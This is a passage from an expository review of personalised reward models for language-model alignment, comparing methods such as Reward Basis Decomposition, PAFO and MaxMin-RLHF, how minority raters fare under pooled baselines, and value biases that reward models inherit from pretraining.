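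In this example every estimate eventually reaches the rater's own taste, because the prior allows some variation around each centre. The same is true of the image model within its 50 scores, since a person's deviation from G can grow as their choices accumulate. It isn't true of variational reward factorisation, because a rater's reward must be a mixture of the basis functions. As a rater's code moves away from all the centres, the differences between its squared distances to them usually grow, and nearly all the weight goes to the nearest function even if it is a poor match. More comparisons can make that placement more certain but can't add a function that fits. In P-GenRM, the search for similar raters has no maximum distance, so a rater unlike anyone else still gets neighbours, whose scores still count for half.

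## Separating what raters share from what is individual

The methods described so far combine a shared part with a personal part, and papers usually report their combined accuracy. A personalised model can then beat an older reward model just because its shared part fits the new raters better. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, Eldagla and colleagues keep the parts separate, so they can delete the personal part from a fitted model and measure how much accuracy drops.

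### Two parts with two penalties

Like LoRe, Reward Basis Decomposition scores a frozen representation with shared basis functions. But it splits each rater's weights into population weights, which are the same for everyone, and the rater's personal departure from them.

Applying the population weights to the basis functions gives the population direction. This is the method's shared baseline, an average fitted to the raters and not a pretrained reward head. Applying a rater's departure to the same functions gives that rater's departure direction. All weights can be negative. The fit minimises

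average loss per pair + λ_pop × |population direction|² + λ_δ × average over raters of |departure direction|²,

where |…| is the length of a direction. The first penalty pulls the population direction toward zero. The second pulls each rater toward the population direction. Both apply to the reward directions and not to the weights, because one could double every basis function and halve every weight without changing a single score.

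A rater with more pairs has a larger share of the average loss, so that rater's reward model can move further from the baseline. But if every rater supplied twice as many pairs, the shares would stay the same, and the pull toward the baseline would be as strong as before even though each rater's data had become more reliable. Engineers therefore need to retune λ_δ when a dataset grows.

Eldagla and colleagues chose the strengths using validation data. For λ_δ they chose 10, the largest value they tried in that search. But accuracy differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between settings, so the choice is weak evidence that raters need a strong pull toward the shared baseline.

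### Deleting the personal part

The main experiment used 200 raters from Community Alignment, five random seeds and between 1 and 20 basis functions. With five or more basis functions, Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3.0 points above the pretrained head on held-out pairs. The corrected LoRe memorised its training pairs and scored 3.2 points below the pretrained head on held-out pairs. The penalties kept Reward Basis Decomposition from memorising its training pairs. It scored 72.5% on those pairs and about 67% on held-out ones.

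The researchers then set every departure to zero and scored the held-out pairs again. Accuracy changed by −0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. The paper is inconsistent about whether the departures helped or hurt, but the difference is too small to matter. The whole gain over the pretrained head therefore came from the population direction.

The size of that gain is less certain than its small spread between seeds suggests. In a separate fit on one split of the data, the population direction scored 70.5% and the head 63.6%, a gap of almost 7 points compared with 3.

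The population direction also predicts the preferences of people it was not fitted to. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters into halves and fitted a direction to each. The direction fitted to one half correctly ranked 67.0% of the other half's held-out pairs, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that other half.

Deleting the departures after fitting measures only what they add to predictions. They could also have helped during fitting, by accounting for individual differences that would otherwise distort the population direction. A single direction fitted by ordinary logistic regression reached 64.9% on the split where the population direction reached 70.5%. The researchers describe no penalty on that regression, so overfitting may explain the difference. Fitting one direction with the same penalty and no departures would show whether the departures helped during fitting.

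### Weaker penalties and more data

The fitted departures seem to have been so small that deleting them could hardly change anything. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted the model on five different splits, the population directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.8649. The raters' personal directions had the same average similarity to four decimal places, as we would expect if each personal direction were almost a copy of the population direction.

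A more demanding test is to weaken the penalty and let the departures grow. The researchers tried nine penalty strengths between 0 and 16, and the departures' contribution was within the noise at all of them. With no penalty, the contribution was −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

Even then, early stopping may also have kept the departures small. Training stops when the validation results level off, which keeps a rater near the starting point, as it does in meta reward modelling. Every rater's pairs update the population weights, but only one rater's pairs update each departure, so the population weights can be mostly trained before the departures have moved far.

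Raters with more pairs showed no gain either, whether the minimum was 200 pairs (141 raters) or 250 (37 raters). But the typical rater had 225 pairs, so these groups did not have much more data than the typical rater.

The researchers fitted the basis and population direction to 140 people, then froze both. For each of 60 new raters, they fitted only a departure from that direction.

| Pairs from each new rater | Population direction alone | With a fitted departure | Difference, in points |
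|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The harm with few pairs may arise because the objective averages over pairs. If the researchers used the same objective for new raters, five pairs had the same total weight against the penalty as fifty, so the penalty was too weak where data were scarcest. That could explain the harm at five pairs, but not why fifty pairs brought no benefit.

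### Tastes planted on purpose

A method may find no personal taste because it cannot detect it, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two experiments in which they knew personal taste was present.

For the first, they invented 60 raters, each with likes and dislikes among ten qualities of a response. All the raters judged responses from a common pool of 1,200, which a language model wrote to vary in these qualities. If each rater had judged responses written for that rater alone, a single direction could have separated those responses from the rest without capturing anyone's taste. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two raters disagreed about which response was better.

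On one split, a single direction for all raters ranked 52% of held-out pairs correctly, while each rater's own fitted direction ranked 91% correctly. Averaged over four random seeds, a rater's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to another rater chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, that difference was about zero.

The second experiment added an artificial preference to real data. For each PRISM pair, the researchers took the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and replaced its component along one direction with a signal, positive for half of the raters and negative for the other half. Each rater had 15 pairs. Without the signal, the fitted model's held-out accuracy was 54%. With a signal half as long as the median difference between two responses, accuracy rose to 83%.

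Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a strong taste, but the planted signal was very strong. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of its length. The planted signal was 32 times that size and appeared in every pair. The invented raters were also easier to predict than real people, because they never chose against their tastes and the researchers dropped pairs on which the raters were nearly indifferent.

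The 54% without a signal is also puzzling, because the population direction reached 63% on PRISM in the main analysis, and removing one direction out of 4,096 should hardly lower that. The control probably used fewer raters or different penalties, so its success doesn't guarantee that the main fit would have recovered the same signal. Eldagla and colleagues say that the controls do not rule out weaker tastes, or tastes encoded differently.

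### How much of the disagreement is noise

Raters' choices may be too inconsistent to reveal their tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, where only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, so consistency might have been somewhat higher if raters had been forced to choose.

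Suppose a rater picks the response they like better with probability p each time they see a pair, independently. Their two choices then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. If p varies between pairs, its average must be below 0.8 to give the same agreement. Even a perfect model of these raters could therefore predict at most about 80% of their choices.

If Community Alignment's raters are about as consistent, the 67% that Reward Basis Decomposition reached is still up to 13 points below that ceiling. A better pooled model might close some of the gap, but noise alone doesn't rule out a gain from personalising. Noise does mean that each rater must supply more comparisons before a departure from the shared baseline becomes visible.

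Noise in individual answers can also look like a difference between people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gave participants some moral scenarios more than once. They changed their answers more often on difficult scenarios, and they agreed with one another much less on the scenarios where individuals changed their answers most. Part of the disagreement in a preference dataset may therefore come from raters who would answer differently if asked again.

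### Tastes the responses or the representation may hide

PRISM's responses may be too alike to reveal some tastes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the human choices with those of a language model told to favour one set of values, such as traditional ones. This artificial rater had strong and fairly consistent preferences, but language models fine-tuned on its choices between PRISM's responses moved toward those values little more often than chance. When the rater chose between newly generated responses that differed in values, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original models.

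This is a good reason to discount the null result on PRISM, at least for preferences about values. It is a weaker objection to the result on Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues built that dataset from deliberately varied responses.

Skywork's frozen representation may also be an obstacle. If it doesn't encode some quality of a response, no reward head can reward that quality. Neither planted-taste experiment tests this, because in both the representation contained the taste by construction. The invented raters' tastes were directions in the representation, and the PRISM signal was inserted directly into it.

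Training the whole model could add missing features. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues report that their trained eight-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier personalised model by 2.77% on average. But their model also writes out its reasoning and uses criteria that raters have stated, so the gain may have nothing to do with the representation. When Lee and colleagues trained all of a small model in their rerun of LoRe, they found no advantage on PRISM over pooling.

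A model that reads a rater's history can also become more accurate without learning the rater's taste. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that receive a rater's past comparisons in the prompt. On one dataset, adding these comparisons raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%. But when the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes, an average of 86% of the predictions they checked stayed the same. They suspect that the models pick up other clues, such as the questions a person has asked before.

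This swap and the comparison with another rater's direction both test whether the prediction depends on what this person preferred. A gain in accuracy from a rater's history is hard to interpret without at least one of these tests.

### Tastes that depend on the prompt

Reward Basis Decomposition gives each rater a weight on each feature that is the same for every prompt, which limits how well it can capture tastes that depend on context. Similarly, someone who drinks iced coffee in July and hot coffee in January has strong tastes, but a single weight on temperature would average them to almost nothing. The method's representation does cover the prompt and the response together, so a feature could in principle mean "too long for this question".

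Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiPersona* that personalised reward models mix people's stable traits with the needs of a particular situation. Their method assigns a rater's past comparisons to entries in a shared list of personas, so one person can have several. It combines these entries with the current prompt to score a response. They report higher accuracy than LoRe, meta reward modelling and other methods, especially when the new situation differs from those in the rater's history. The result fits the idea that tastes depend on the prompt, but the method also uses a different encoder, which could account for some of the gain.

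In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much the prompt matters for raters as a group. They predicted choices from the responses alone, then added terms for how the prompt and responses interact. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding these terms raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, although on one dataset it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The prompt could matter more for differences between individuals, which this test didn't measure.

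### One personal weight that does help

Movva and colleagues also found a gain from personal weights on Community Alignment, where Reward Basis Decomposition found none. They trained a small network to represent the difference between two responses with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair, and used a language model to write a short description of each feature. They then estimated how much each feature affects choices on average and how much that effect varies between raters.

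Raters differed far more over whether a response uses prose or a list than over any other feature. The average weight on prose was −0.37, so raters tend to prefer lists, but the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. An estimated 18% of raters prefer prose.

They personalised only the weight on this feature. They fitted a shared model to raters with few judgements, then adjusted that weight for each rater with many judgements. A squared penalty pulled each adjustment toward zero, with its strength set by the measured variation between raters. AUC on each rater's other conversations rose as they used more of the rater's data, by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those in which the responses differed most in format gave a larger gain than choosing at random.

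The gain was statistically significant, but the test was somewhat favourable because the researchers appear to have picked the feature using data that included the raters they later tested. The shared model was also fairly weak. Predictions from the 32 features had an AUC of 0.687 on this dataset, compared with 0.769 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC can also rise when a model's confidence about a pair changes, even if it still predicts the same winner.

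These differences don't fully explain the conflict, because a real taste for prose should also help Reward Basis Decomposition predict winners. A missing feature is also an unlikely cause, since Eldagla and colleagues found a clear and repeatable direction for formatting in Skywork's representation.

The amount of data was also similar. Sixteen conversations of two to four turns contain 32 to 64 choices. In the main experiment with Reward Basis Decomposition, the typical rater had 225 pairs, which came from 75 choices at three pairs per choice. About 45 of those choices were in the training data. New raters had less data, since even 50 pairs come from only about 17 choices.

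A more likely explanation is how many things each method tries to learn about a rater. We can estimate the effect of this number with the shrinkage formula from the second section, treating scores as roughly normal and each choice as one comparison. Suppose a shared model predicts 67% of choices, and raters differ only in their weight on prose, with the standard deviation of 0.42 that Movva and colleagues measured. A model that knew every rater's weight exactly would predict about 68.3%, so learning individual weights on prose, the most divisive feature, would add little more than one percentage point.

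With 45 comparisons per rater, the noise variance of an estimated weight is at least 4/45, or about 0.09, and the real variance between raters is 0.42², or about 0.18. A penalty chosen for this one feature keeps about two-thirds of each rater's estimated departure from the shared weight, and accuracy rises by about 0.9 points.

Now suppose the model estimates departures in eight directions, as Reward Basis Decomposition does with eight basis functions, and raters differ in only one of them. The other seven contribute only noise. A single penalty has to cover all eight directions, so the best weight on a rater's own estimate falls to

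0.18 / (0.18 + 8 × 0.09) = 0.20.

The model then keeps only a fifth of the departure on prose, and accuracy rises by about 0.3 points. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from zero in the deletion test, where the result varied by 0.19 points between runs. If the eight basis functions didn't capture the difference between prose and lists at all, accuracy would not rise.

Movva and colleagues also say that raters in Community Alignment supply too little data to estimate personal weights on many features at once. The null result therefore casts more doubt on whether a general departure can be estimated from this much data than on whether individual taste exists. A version of Reward Basis Decomposition with a separate penalty for each direction, set by how much raters vary along it, could test this explanation on the same 200 raters.

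## Which raters set the baseline and how minority raters fare

In the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, modelling each rater's departures from the shared baseline added almost nothing to accuracy. If that is typical, the scores a model predicts for a rater depend almost entirely on whose preferences went into the baseline. Engineers can average over raters in several ways, and the results can favour opposite answers, so averaging does not guarantee a neutral baseline.

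### Counting raters, comparisons or precision

Suppose ten raters supply 300 comparisons each and ninety supply 15 each. The first ten are 10% of the raters but supply 69% of the comparisons.

LoRe weights raters equally, so the ten have 10% of the influence on the basis. Reward Basis Decomposition weights comparisons equally, so the ten have 69%. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a jury of personalised reward models, names LoRe as a suitable method but writes the loss as a plain sum over comparisons, without LoRe's division by each rater's number of comparisons. Under that loss, the ten would also have 69% of the influence.

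In PEBS, Raj estimates the population slope by weighting each rater's slope by its precision, 1/V, where V is the variance of the slope's noise. V is smaller when a rater gives more ratings or when the reward model's scores for the rated responses are more spread out. If the spread is the same for everyone, the ten raters again have 69% of the weight. If the scores for their responses had half the variance of the other raters', they would have 53%.

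Weighting by 1/V makes sense if all raters have the same true slope and only the noise differs. If their true slopes differ, 300 ratings from one person still describe only that person, so the least noisy estimate of the average weights each rater by 1/(τ² + V), where τ² is the real variance between raters. With the PRISM values for offsets given earlier, that formula would cut the ten raters' weight from 69% to about 13%.

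The choice matters most when prolific raters have different tastes from the rest. Suppose the ten prolific raters have a taste for brevity of −1.25 and the other ninety have a taste of +1.25. If the baseline is a weighted average of tastes, it is +1.0 when every rater has equal weight and −0.47 when every comparison does. Under the second rule, a new rater gets long answers even though nine in ten raters prefer short ones.

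Preparing the data can also change how much weight each rater gets. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language raters with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of them, which gives everyone else a weight of zero. Another common step is to replace several people's votes on a pair with one majority label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that this discards the disagreement as noise. A rater who loses the vote has no influence on that pair, whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

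### Minorities of people, of data and of preferences

The ten prolific raters supplied most of the data, although they are a minority of the raters. A minority rater here means someone whose preferences are uncommon among the raters, whatever their demographic group. Demographic traits hardly predicted the rating habits that Raj fitted on PRISM, so giving more weight to a small demographic group may do little for people with unusual tastes.

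The same person can also be in the majority on one quality and in the minority on another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes someone with uncommon preferences about formality, detail and communication style, whom a model trained on average preferences serves badly on all three. If people split 60 to 40 on each of these qualities independently, only 22% are in the majority on all three. The other 78% are in the minority on at least one, including 6% who are in the minority on all three.

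Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding who counts as a minority rater. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a majority vote on each pair and classes users as a minority if they agree with the vote less than half the time. A dataset may have no minority users by this test. For example, the five most active Reddit TL;DR workers each agreed with the vote on 81% to 87% of pairs, although their own votes helped decide it.

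*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies minority users by their support rate, which is the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over all of a user's choices. In one of its datasets, the minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. This rule always produces a minority, even in a population where everyone nearly agrees.

### Why pooling misstates the minority more

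Li and colleagues prove that a model which assumes uniform preferences is further from the minority's true preferences than from the majority's. The argument takes two lines. If a share s of the comparisons comes from the majority, the pooled probability that a rater prefers response A is

pooled = s × majority's probability + (1 − s) × minority's probability.

The pooled probability differs from the minority's by s times the gap between the two groups, and from the majority's by (1 − s) times that gap. When s is 0.9, the pooled model's error is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority. If the majority's taste for brevity is +1.25, the minority's is −1.25, and two responses differ by one unit of brevity, the majority picks the shorter one 78% of the time and the minority 22%. The pooled model predicts 72%, which is 6 points off for the majority and 50 points off for the minority.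 Because s is a share of comparisons, not raters, the ten prolific raters above would count as the majority here.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to the language model trained on the pooled reward. It derives a lower bound on how much reward a group loses compared with a language model built for that group alone. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's weight in the data, and to a measure of how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than other groups'. In an experiment with film reviews, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

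Both proofs concern a single reward for everybody. A personalised reward model could in principle avoid the problem completely, because its form doesn't require it to give minority raters the majority's scores.

### Personalised models with the same gap

Zhao and colleagues tested whether personalised models avoid it. They built 100 simulated users from PersonalLLM, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. A second dataset, DSP, contains responses to the same prompts in different styles, such as academic, business and literary. For DSP, they created 500 users who each always prefer one style. Of these users, 60% prefer one style, 25% prefer another, and 5% prefer each of the other three. The three 5% groups form the minority.

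The table gives held-out accuracy for each group. Group preference optimisation trains a small network across many raters to predict someone's choices from a few examples. P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, gives each user a learned embedding.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
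| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority given more weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The pooled model scores 31.5% on DSP, well below chance, as expected from the test design. Each test pair compares the user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random. For a minority user, two of those four are the popular styles, which a pooled model should always rank higher, and the other two are minority styles, against which it should be right half the time. A pooled model that had learned the vote shares perfectly would therefore score about 25% for the minority.

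Two of the personalised methods did no better than pooling for minority users on PersonalLLM, and barely differed from it on DSP. Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which sums the loss over all comparisons, so common preferences supply most of the signal. P-RLHF did much better for minority users on both datasets, but a gap of 19 points remained on PersonalLLM.

PAFO tries to close the gap by first training a personalised model on all raters, which mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then trains a copy of that model further on each minority group's comparisons alone, producing a specialist for that group. Each specialist predicts its own group's preferences well but other groups' preferences poorly. On DSP, specialised training raised minority accuracy to 82.7% but cut majority accuracy to 49.4%.

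The last step, distillation, combines these models into one. A student model starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each training pair, the teacher is the model that matches the user's group label, and the student learns to predict the preferred response with the same confidence as the teacher. A second loss term trains the student directly on the recorded choices. When Zhao and colleagues used the general model as the teacher for every pair, minority accuracy hardly rose above P-RLHF's, so the benefit depends on choosing the teacher by group.

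PAFO needs the group labels only in training. Afterwards it scores responses using the user's embedding and a few past choices. But the labels depend on support rates, and computing a support rate requires knowing how every other user would judge the same pairs. That was easy in the simulation, but PRISM's participants hardly ever judged the same pair. Engineers would have to predict the missing choices, and those predictions are likely to be worst for the people the method is meant to find.

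Much of PAFO's advantage over the pooled model also comes from P-RLHF, which it builds on. P-RLHF alone accounts for about 14 of the 18 points gained by PersonalLLM's minority and 38 of the 43 gained by DSP's. PAFO is also close to simple reweighting on PersonalLLM, where it correctly ranked 225 of the 300 test pairs from the 15 minority users and reweighting ranked 220. The case for PAFO is stronger on DSP, where the majority lost 2 points under reweighting and none under PAFO.

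Zhang and colleagues found contrary evidence from real raters when they checked whether P-GenRM favours common preferences on PRISM. The model sorts descriptions of raters into clusters of very different sizes, but its accuracy was almost the same averaged over clusters (65.2%) as over samples (65.3%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote the descriptions itself. If it missed a rater's unusual taste, that rater could be in a large cluster and lower the cluster's accuracy only slightly.

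### One user against seven

Dong and colleagues studied individual users instead of groups. They used eight of PersonalLLM's reward models as simulated users and trained several kinds of reward model on the simulated users' choices. User 8 agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. The averages below are over all eight users.

| Method | Average | User 3 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
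| Pooled model | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| Variational preference learning | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
| Group preference optimisation | 72% | 76% | 49% | 81% |
| P-RLHF | 84% | 85% | 88% | 57% |
| A separate model for each user | 81% | 77% | 73% | 71% |

Variational preference learning scored the same as the pooled model, to the nearest percentage point, for all eight users, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

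P-RLHF had the best average of the five, but User 8 would have been 14 points better off with a separate model. User 7, whom the pooled model also served badly, gained 15 points from sharing. So a user whom the pooled model serves badly won't necessarily do better alone. They may still have something in common with the other users that a more flexible shared model can use.

These users suited separate models because they never contradict themselves and supplied far more comparisons than most real raters do. The amount of data and the strength of the disagreement both change the result. On P-SOUPS, where six simulated users hold opposing preferences, separate models trained on 1,000 samples reached 74%, P-RLHF 55% and a pooled model 50%. With 50,000 samples, P-RLHF reached 86% and the separate models 80%. On Reddit TL;DR, where the workers mostly agree, the pooled model was slightly ahead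 with 1,000 samples, at 59%, compared with 57% for P-RLHF and 56% for separate models.

For new PersonalLLM users with 30 comparisons each, the pooled model scored 74%. Fine-tuning it on the new user's comparisons lowered this to 71%, and using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%. Group preference optimisation, which learns from other users how to infer preferences from a few examples, reached 83%, close to the 85% of separate models trained on the full data. But it stayed near 50% on P-SOUPS, and the figures for new users are averages, so they don't show how well it works for a new user with unusual tastes.

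Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability, which they measured with RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The original model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning. After they fine-tuned it separately for each P-SOUPS user, the scores fell to 82% and 77%. Fine-tuning a single model on the users' pooled data lowered them further, to 70% and 58%. With PersonalLLM data, the separate models scored 88% and 83%, and the single model 83% and 75%. The loss seems to come from fine-tuning on these preferences rather than from personalising, which reduced it.

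### Giving minority raters more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on minority raters' comparisons. It needs little extra compute and no new model, but Zhao and colleagues tried multipliers only up to 1.3, which raises the influence of a group with 15% of the data to about 19%. Giving that group half of the influence would take a multiplier of 5.7. Their results are therefore little guide to how well stronger reweighting would work.

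Weighting minority raters heavily makes the baseline noisier. Suppose a baseline rests on 100 equally active raters, ten of them in the minority, and the engineer gives each of the ten a weight of 9 so that both groups count equally. The average is then as noisy as one from 36 equally weighted raters, and ten people account for half its weight. Majority users also start from a baseline further from their own preferences, as they did with the neutral baseline in the earlier two-group example.

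An alternative is to collect more feedback for the group that needs it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited feedback budget between groups that each need a minimum benefit. It proves that maximising the plain average can leave one group with almost nothing, even when another division would meet both groups' minimums. Suitable weights can produce that better division, though someone still has to decide the minimums. The paper's objective also has a setting that prioritises those who benefit least. When that setting is extreme enough, the group weights have no effect and only the worst-off count.

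### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF adopts that extreme rule for training the language model. Chakraborty and colleagues first sort raters into groups by an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. They then look for the language model that maximises

the smallest value, over all groups, of (the group's expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model).

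The drawback of this rule is that it ignores group size. If both coffee drinkers must get the same drink, the rule picks lukewarm, the only one that neither scores below zero. It would make the same choice for 99 people who like iced coffee and one who likes hot. A personalised system that can identify its users doesn't have to make this compromise, so the rule mainly affects what newcomers receive.

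The rule also compares rewards between groups, which Bradley-Terry scores do not support by themselves. Raising all of one group's scores by the same amount can change which group appears worst off. An engineer has to set a common zero point and scale, and this choice can determine which group the language model serves.

Maximising a group's modelled reward helps that group only if the reward model is accurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that under MaxMin-RLHF the minority came near parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so the smallest group, which MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect, has the noisiest model.

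They propose learning a small set of features from everyone and giving each group its own mixture of them, much as LoRe does for individuals. The table shows the minority's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the film reviews, both groups valued brevity, and the minority also wanted positive reviews. In the mathematics task, both valued correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations.

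| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | | | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped small minorities in both tasks. In mathematics it became a disadvantage once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough data to support its own model. Oddly, separate models for mathematics did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and shared features scored lowest at 20%, so differences between training runs may be larger than the small error ranges suggest.

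Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of each group's reward model that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, regardless of how many come from that group. This seems too optimistic, because even a group with no comparisons would then get an accurate reward model, although nothing in the data could reveal its mixture of features.

The worst-off rule also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) describes training with it as unstable and compute-intensive, since it needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning. *APPA* (2026) compared it with its own method, which adapts the groups' weights during training. The worst-off rule often made results more equal across groups than plain averaging did, but results can be equal when every group does rather poorly, and the worst-served group did better under adaptive weights.

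### Reward models that split as the population does

Halpern and colleagues keep several reward models and give each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the two coffee drinkers, a set of two reward models is perfectly calibrated if one scores iced coffee higher, the other scores hot coffee higher, and each has a weight of 0.5.

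Fitting such a set requires vote shares but no rater identities or groups. The method trains one reward model on the observed shares, trains the next on the remaining error, then readjusts the weights and repeats. It needs several people to judge each pair, so it can't use PRISM. With only four votes on an evenly divided question, the observed share is typically 25 percentage points away from the true share.

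Without identities, however, the method cannot recover individual people's preferences. For example, everyone in two populations might care first about length and only then about tone. In one population, half the people like brief, formal answers and half like long, casual ones. In the other, half like brief, casual answers and half like long, formal ones. Both populations split evenly on every pair of responses, so a set of reward models fitted to either one could consist of models that suit nobody in that population.

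A calibrated set of reward models also does not determine which model should serve which person. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing people several answers, letting them choose a model, or picking a model at random in proportion to its weight. With random selection, someone in a 10% minority gets the minority's model one time in ten.

Small groups can disappear from the set as well. A few reward models are enough for good calibration on average. If we picked k people at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. But a random sample of 25 would miss a 5% minority entirely more than a quarter of the time. Leaving that minority out changes no vote share by more than about 5 percentage points, so it barely affects the calibration measure.

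Halpern and colleagues also prove that engineers can keep the set of reward models nearly calibrated while removing outliers, which are models that disagree with the population far more than the best single model does. They present this as protection against extreme or undesirable views, but their score measures only how rare a view is. If 10% of people hold the reverse of everyone else's preferences, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random person 90% of the time and the majority's model 10% of the time. Under the theorem, the minority's model can count as an outlier even if the minority differs only in preferring long answers.

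In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single model that gives each pair a definite winner. This comparison is weak, because a single pooled Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities and, with enough flexibility, can match the vote shares. The better reason to keep several reward models is that each can represent a coherent set of preferences, whereas a pooled model represents only an average.

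### The case for a strong baseline

Every rater starts with no data, and it is hard to predict an unknown rater's preferences better than a fitted average does. Eldagla and colleagues' population direction was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained head on unseen raters. In the example with a 90% majority, a baseline that favours short answers is right about nine newcomers in ten. A neutral baseline would avoid favouring answers the tenth dislikes, but it would not predict what the other nine prefer.

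Averages like these can hide low accuracy for a minority of raters. If accuracy were 40% for 5% of raters and 67% for everyone else, the overall figure would be only about 1.4 points below 67%. Reporting accuracy by support rate would reveal the gap, at least in datasets where enough people judge the same pairs.

A good baseline can also help minority raters. They usually share some preferences with the majority, such as correctness in the mathematics task, and a shared model learns those from far more data than the minority can supply. Their comparisons are also as noisy as anyone else's, so for a rater with few comparisons, a model without the shared part would often fit random noise instead of the majority's preferences.

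The baseline does lasting harm only if a rater's own comparisons cannot overcome it. That can happen in P-GenRM, where the neighbours always keep half the influence, and in LoRe, where the frozen basis limits every new rater. An engineer could start everyone from the average and penalise departures from it less as a rater's comparisons accumulate, which would still let User 8 move away from it.

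## What values the shared baseline carries

A rater's comparisons show only their preferences about qualities on which the responses differed. Someone who has rated only recipes has given no evidence about how an answer should treat religion. For that quality, the weight w on their own estimate is zero, so the model uses the baseline's preference unchanged, however many recipes they rate. The baseline's values therefore affect long-standing raters as well as new ones. The source of those values depends on whether the baseline is a pretrained reward head or an average fitted to the raters.

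### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

One way to find out what a reward model favours is to pick a question with a one-word answer and score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten public reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

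A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one that the same developer trained on the same preference data scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, the choice of base model (the language model developers start from) explained about 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using a word list from psychology. The list separates words about individual goals (agency), such as "success" and "ability", from words about relationships (communion), such as "family" and "friends". The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. As answers to "best", the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based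 models did, and communion words lower. The gaps were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

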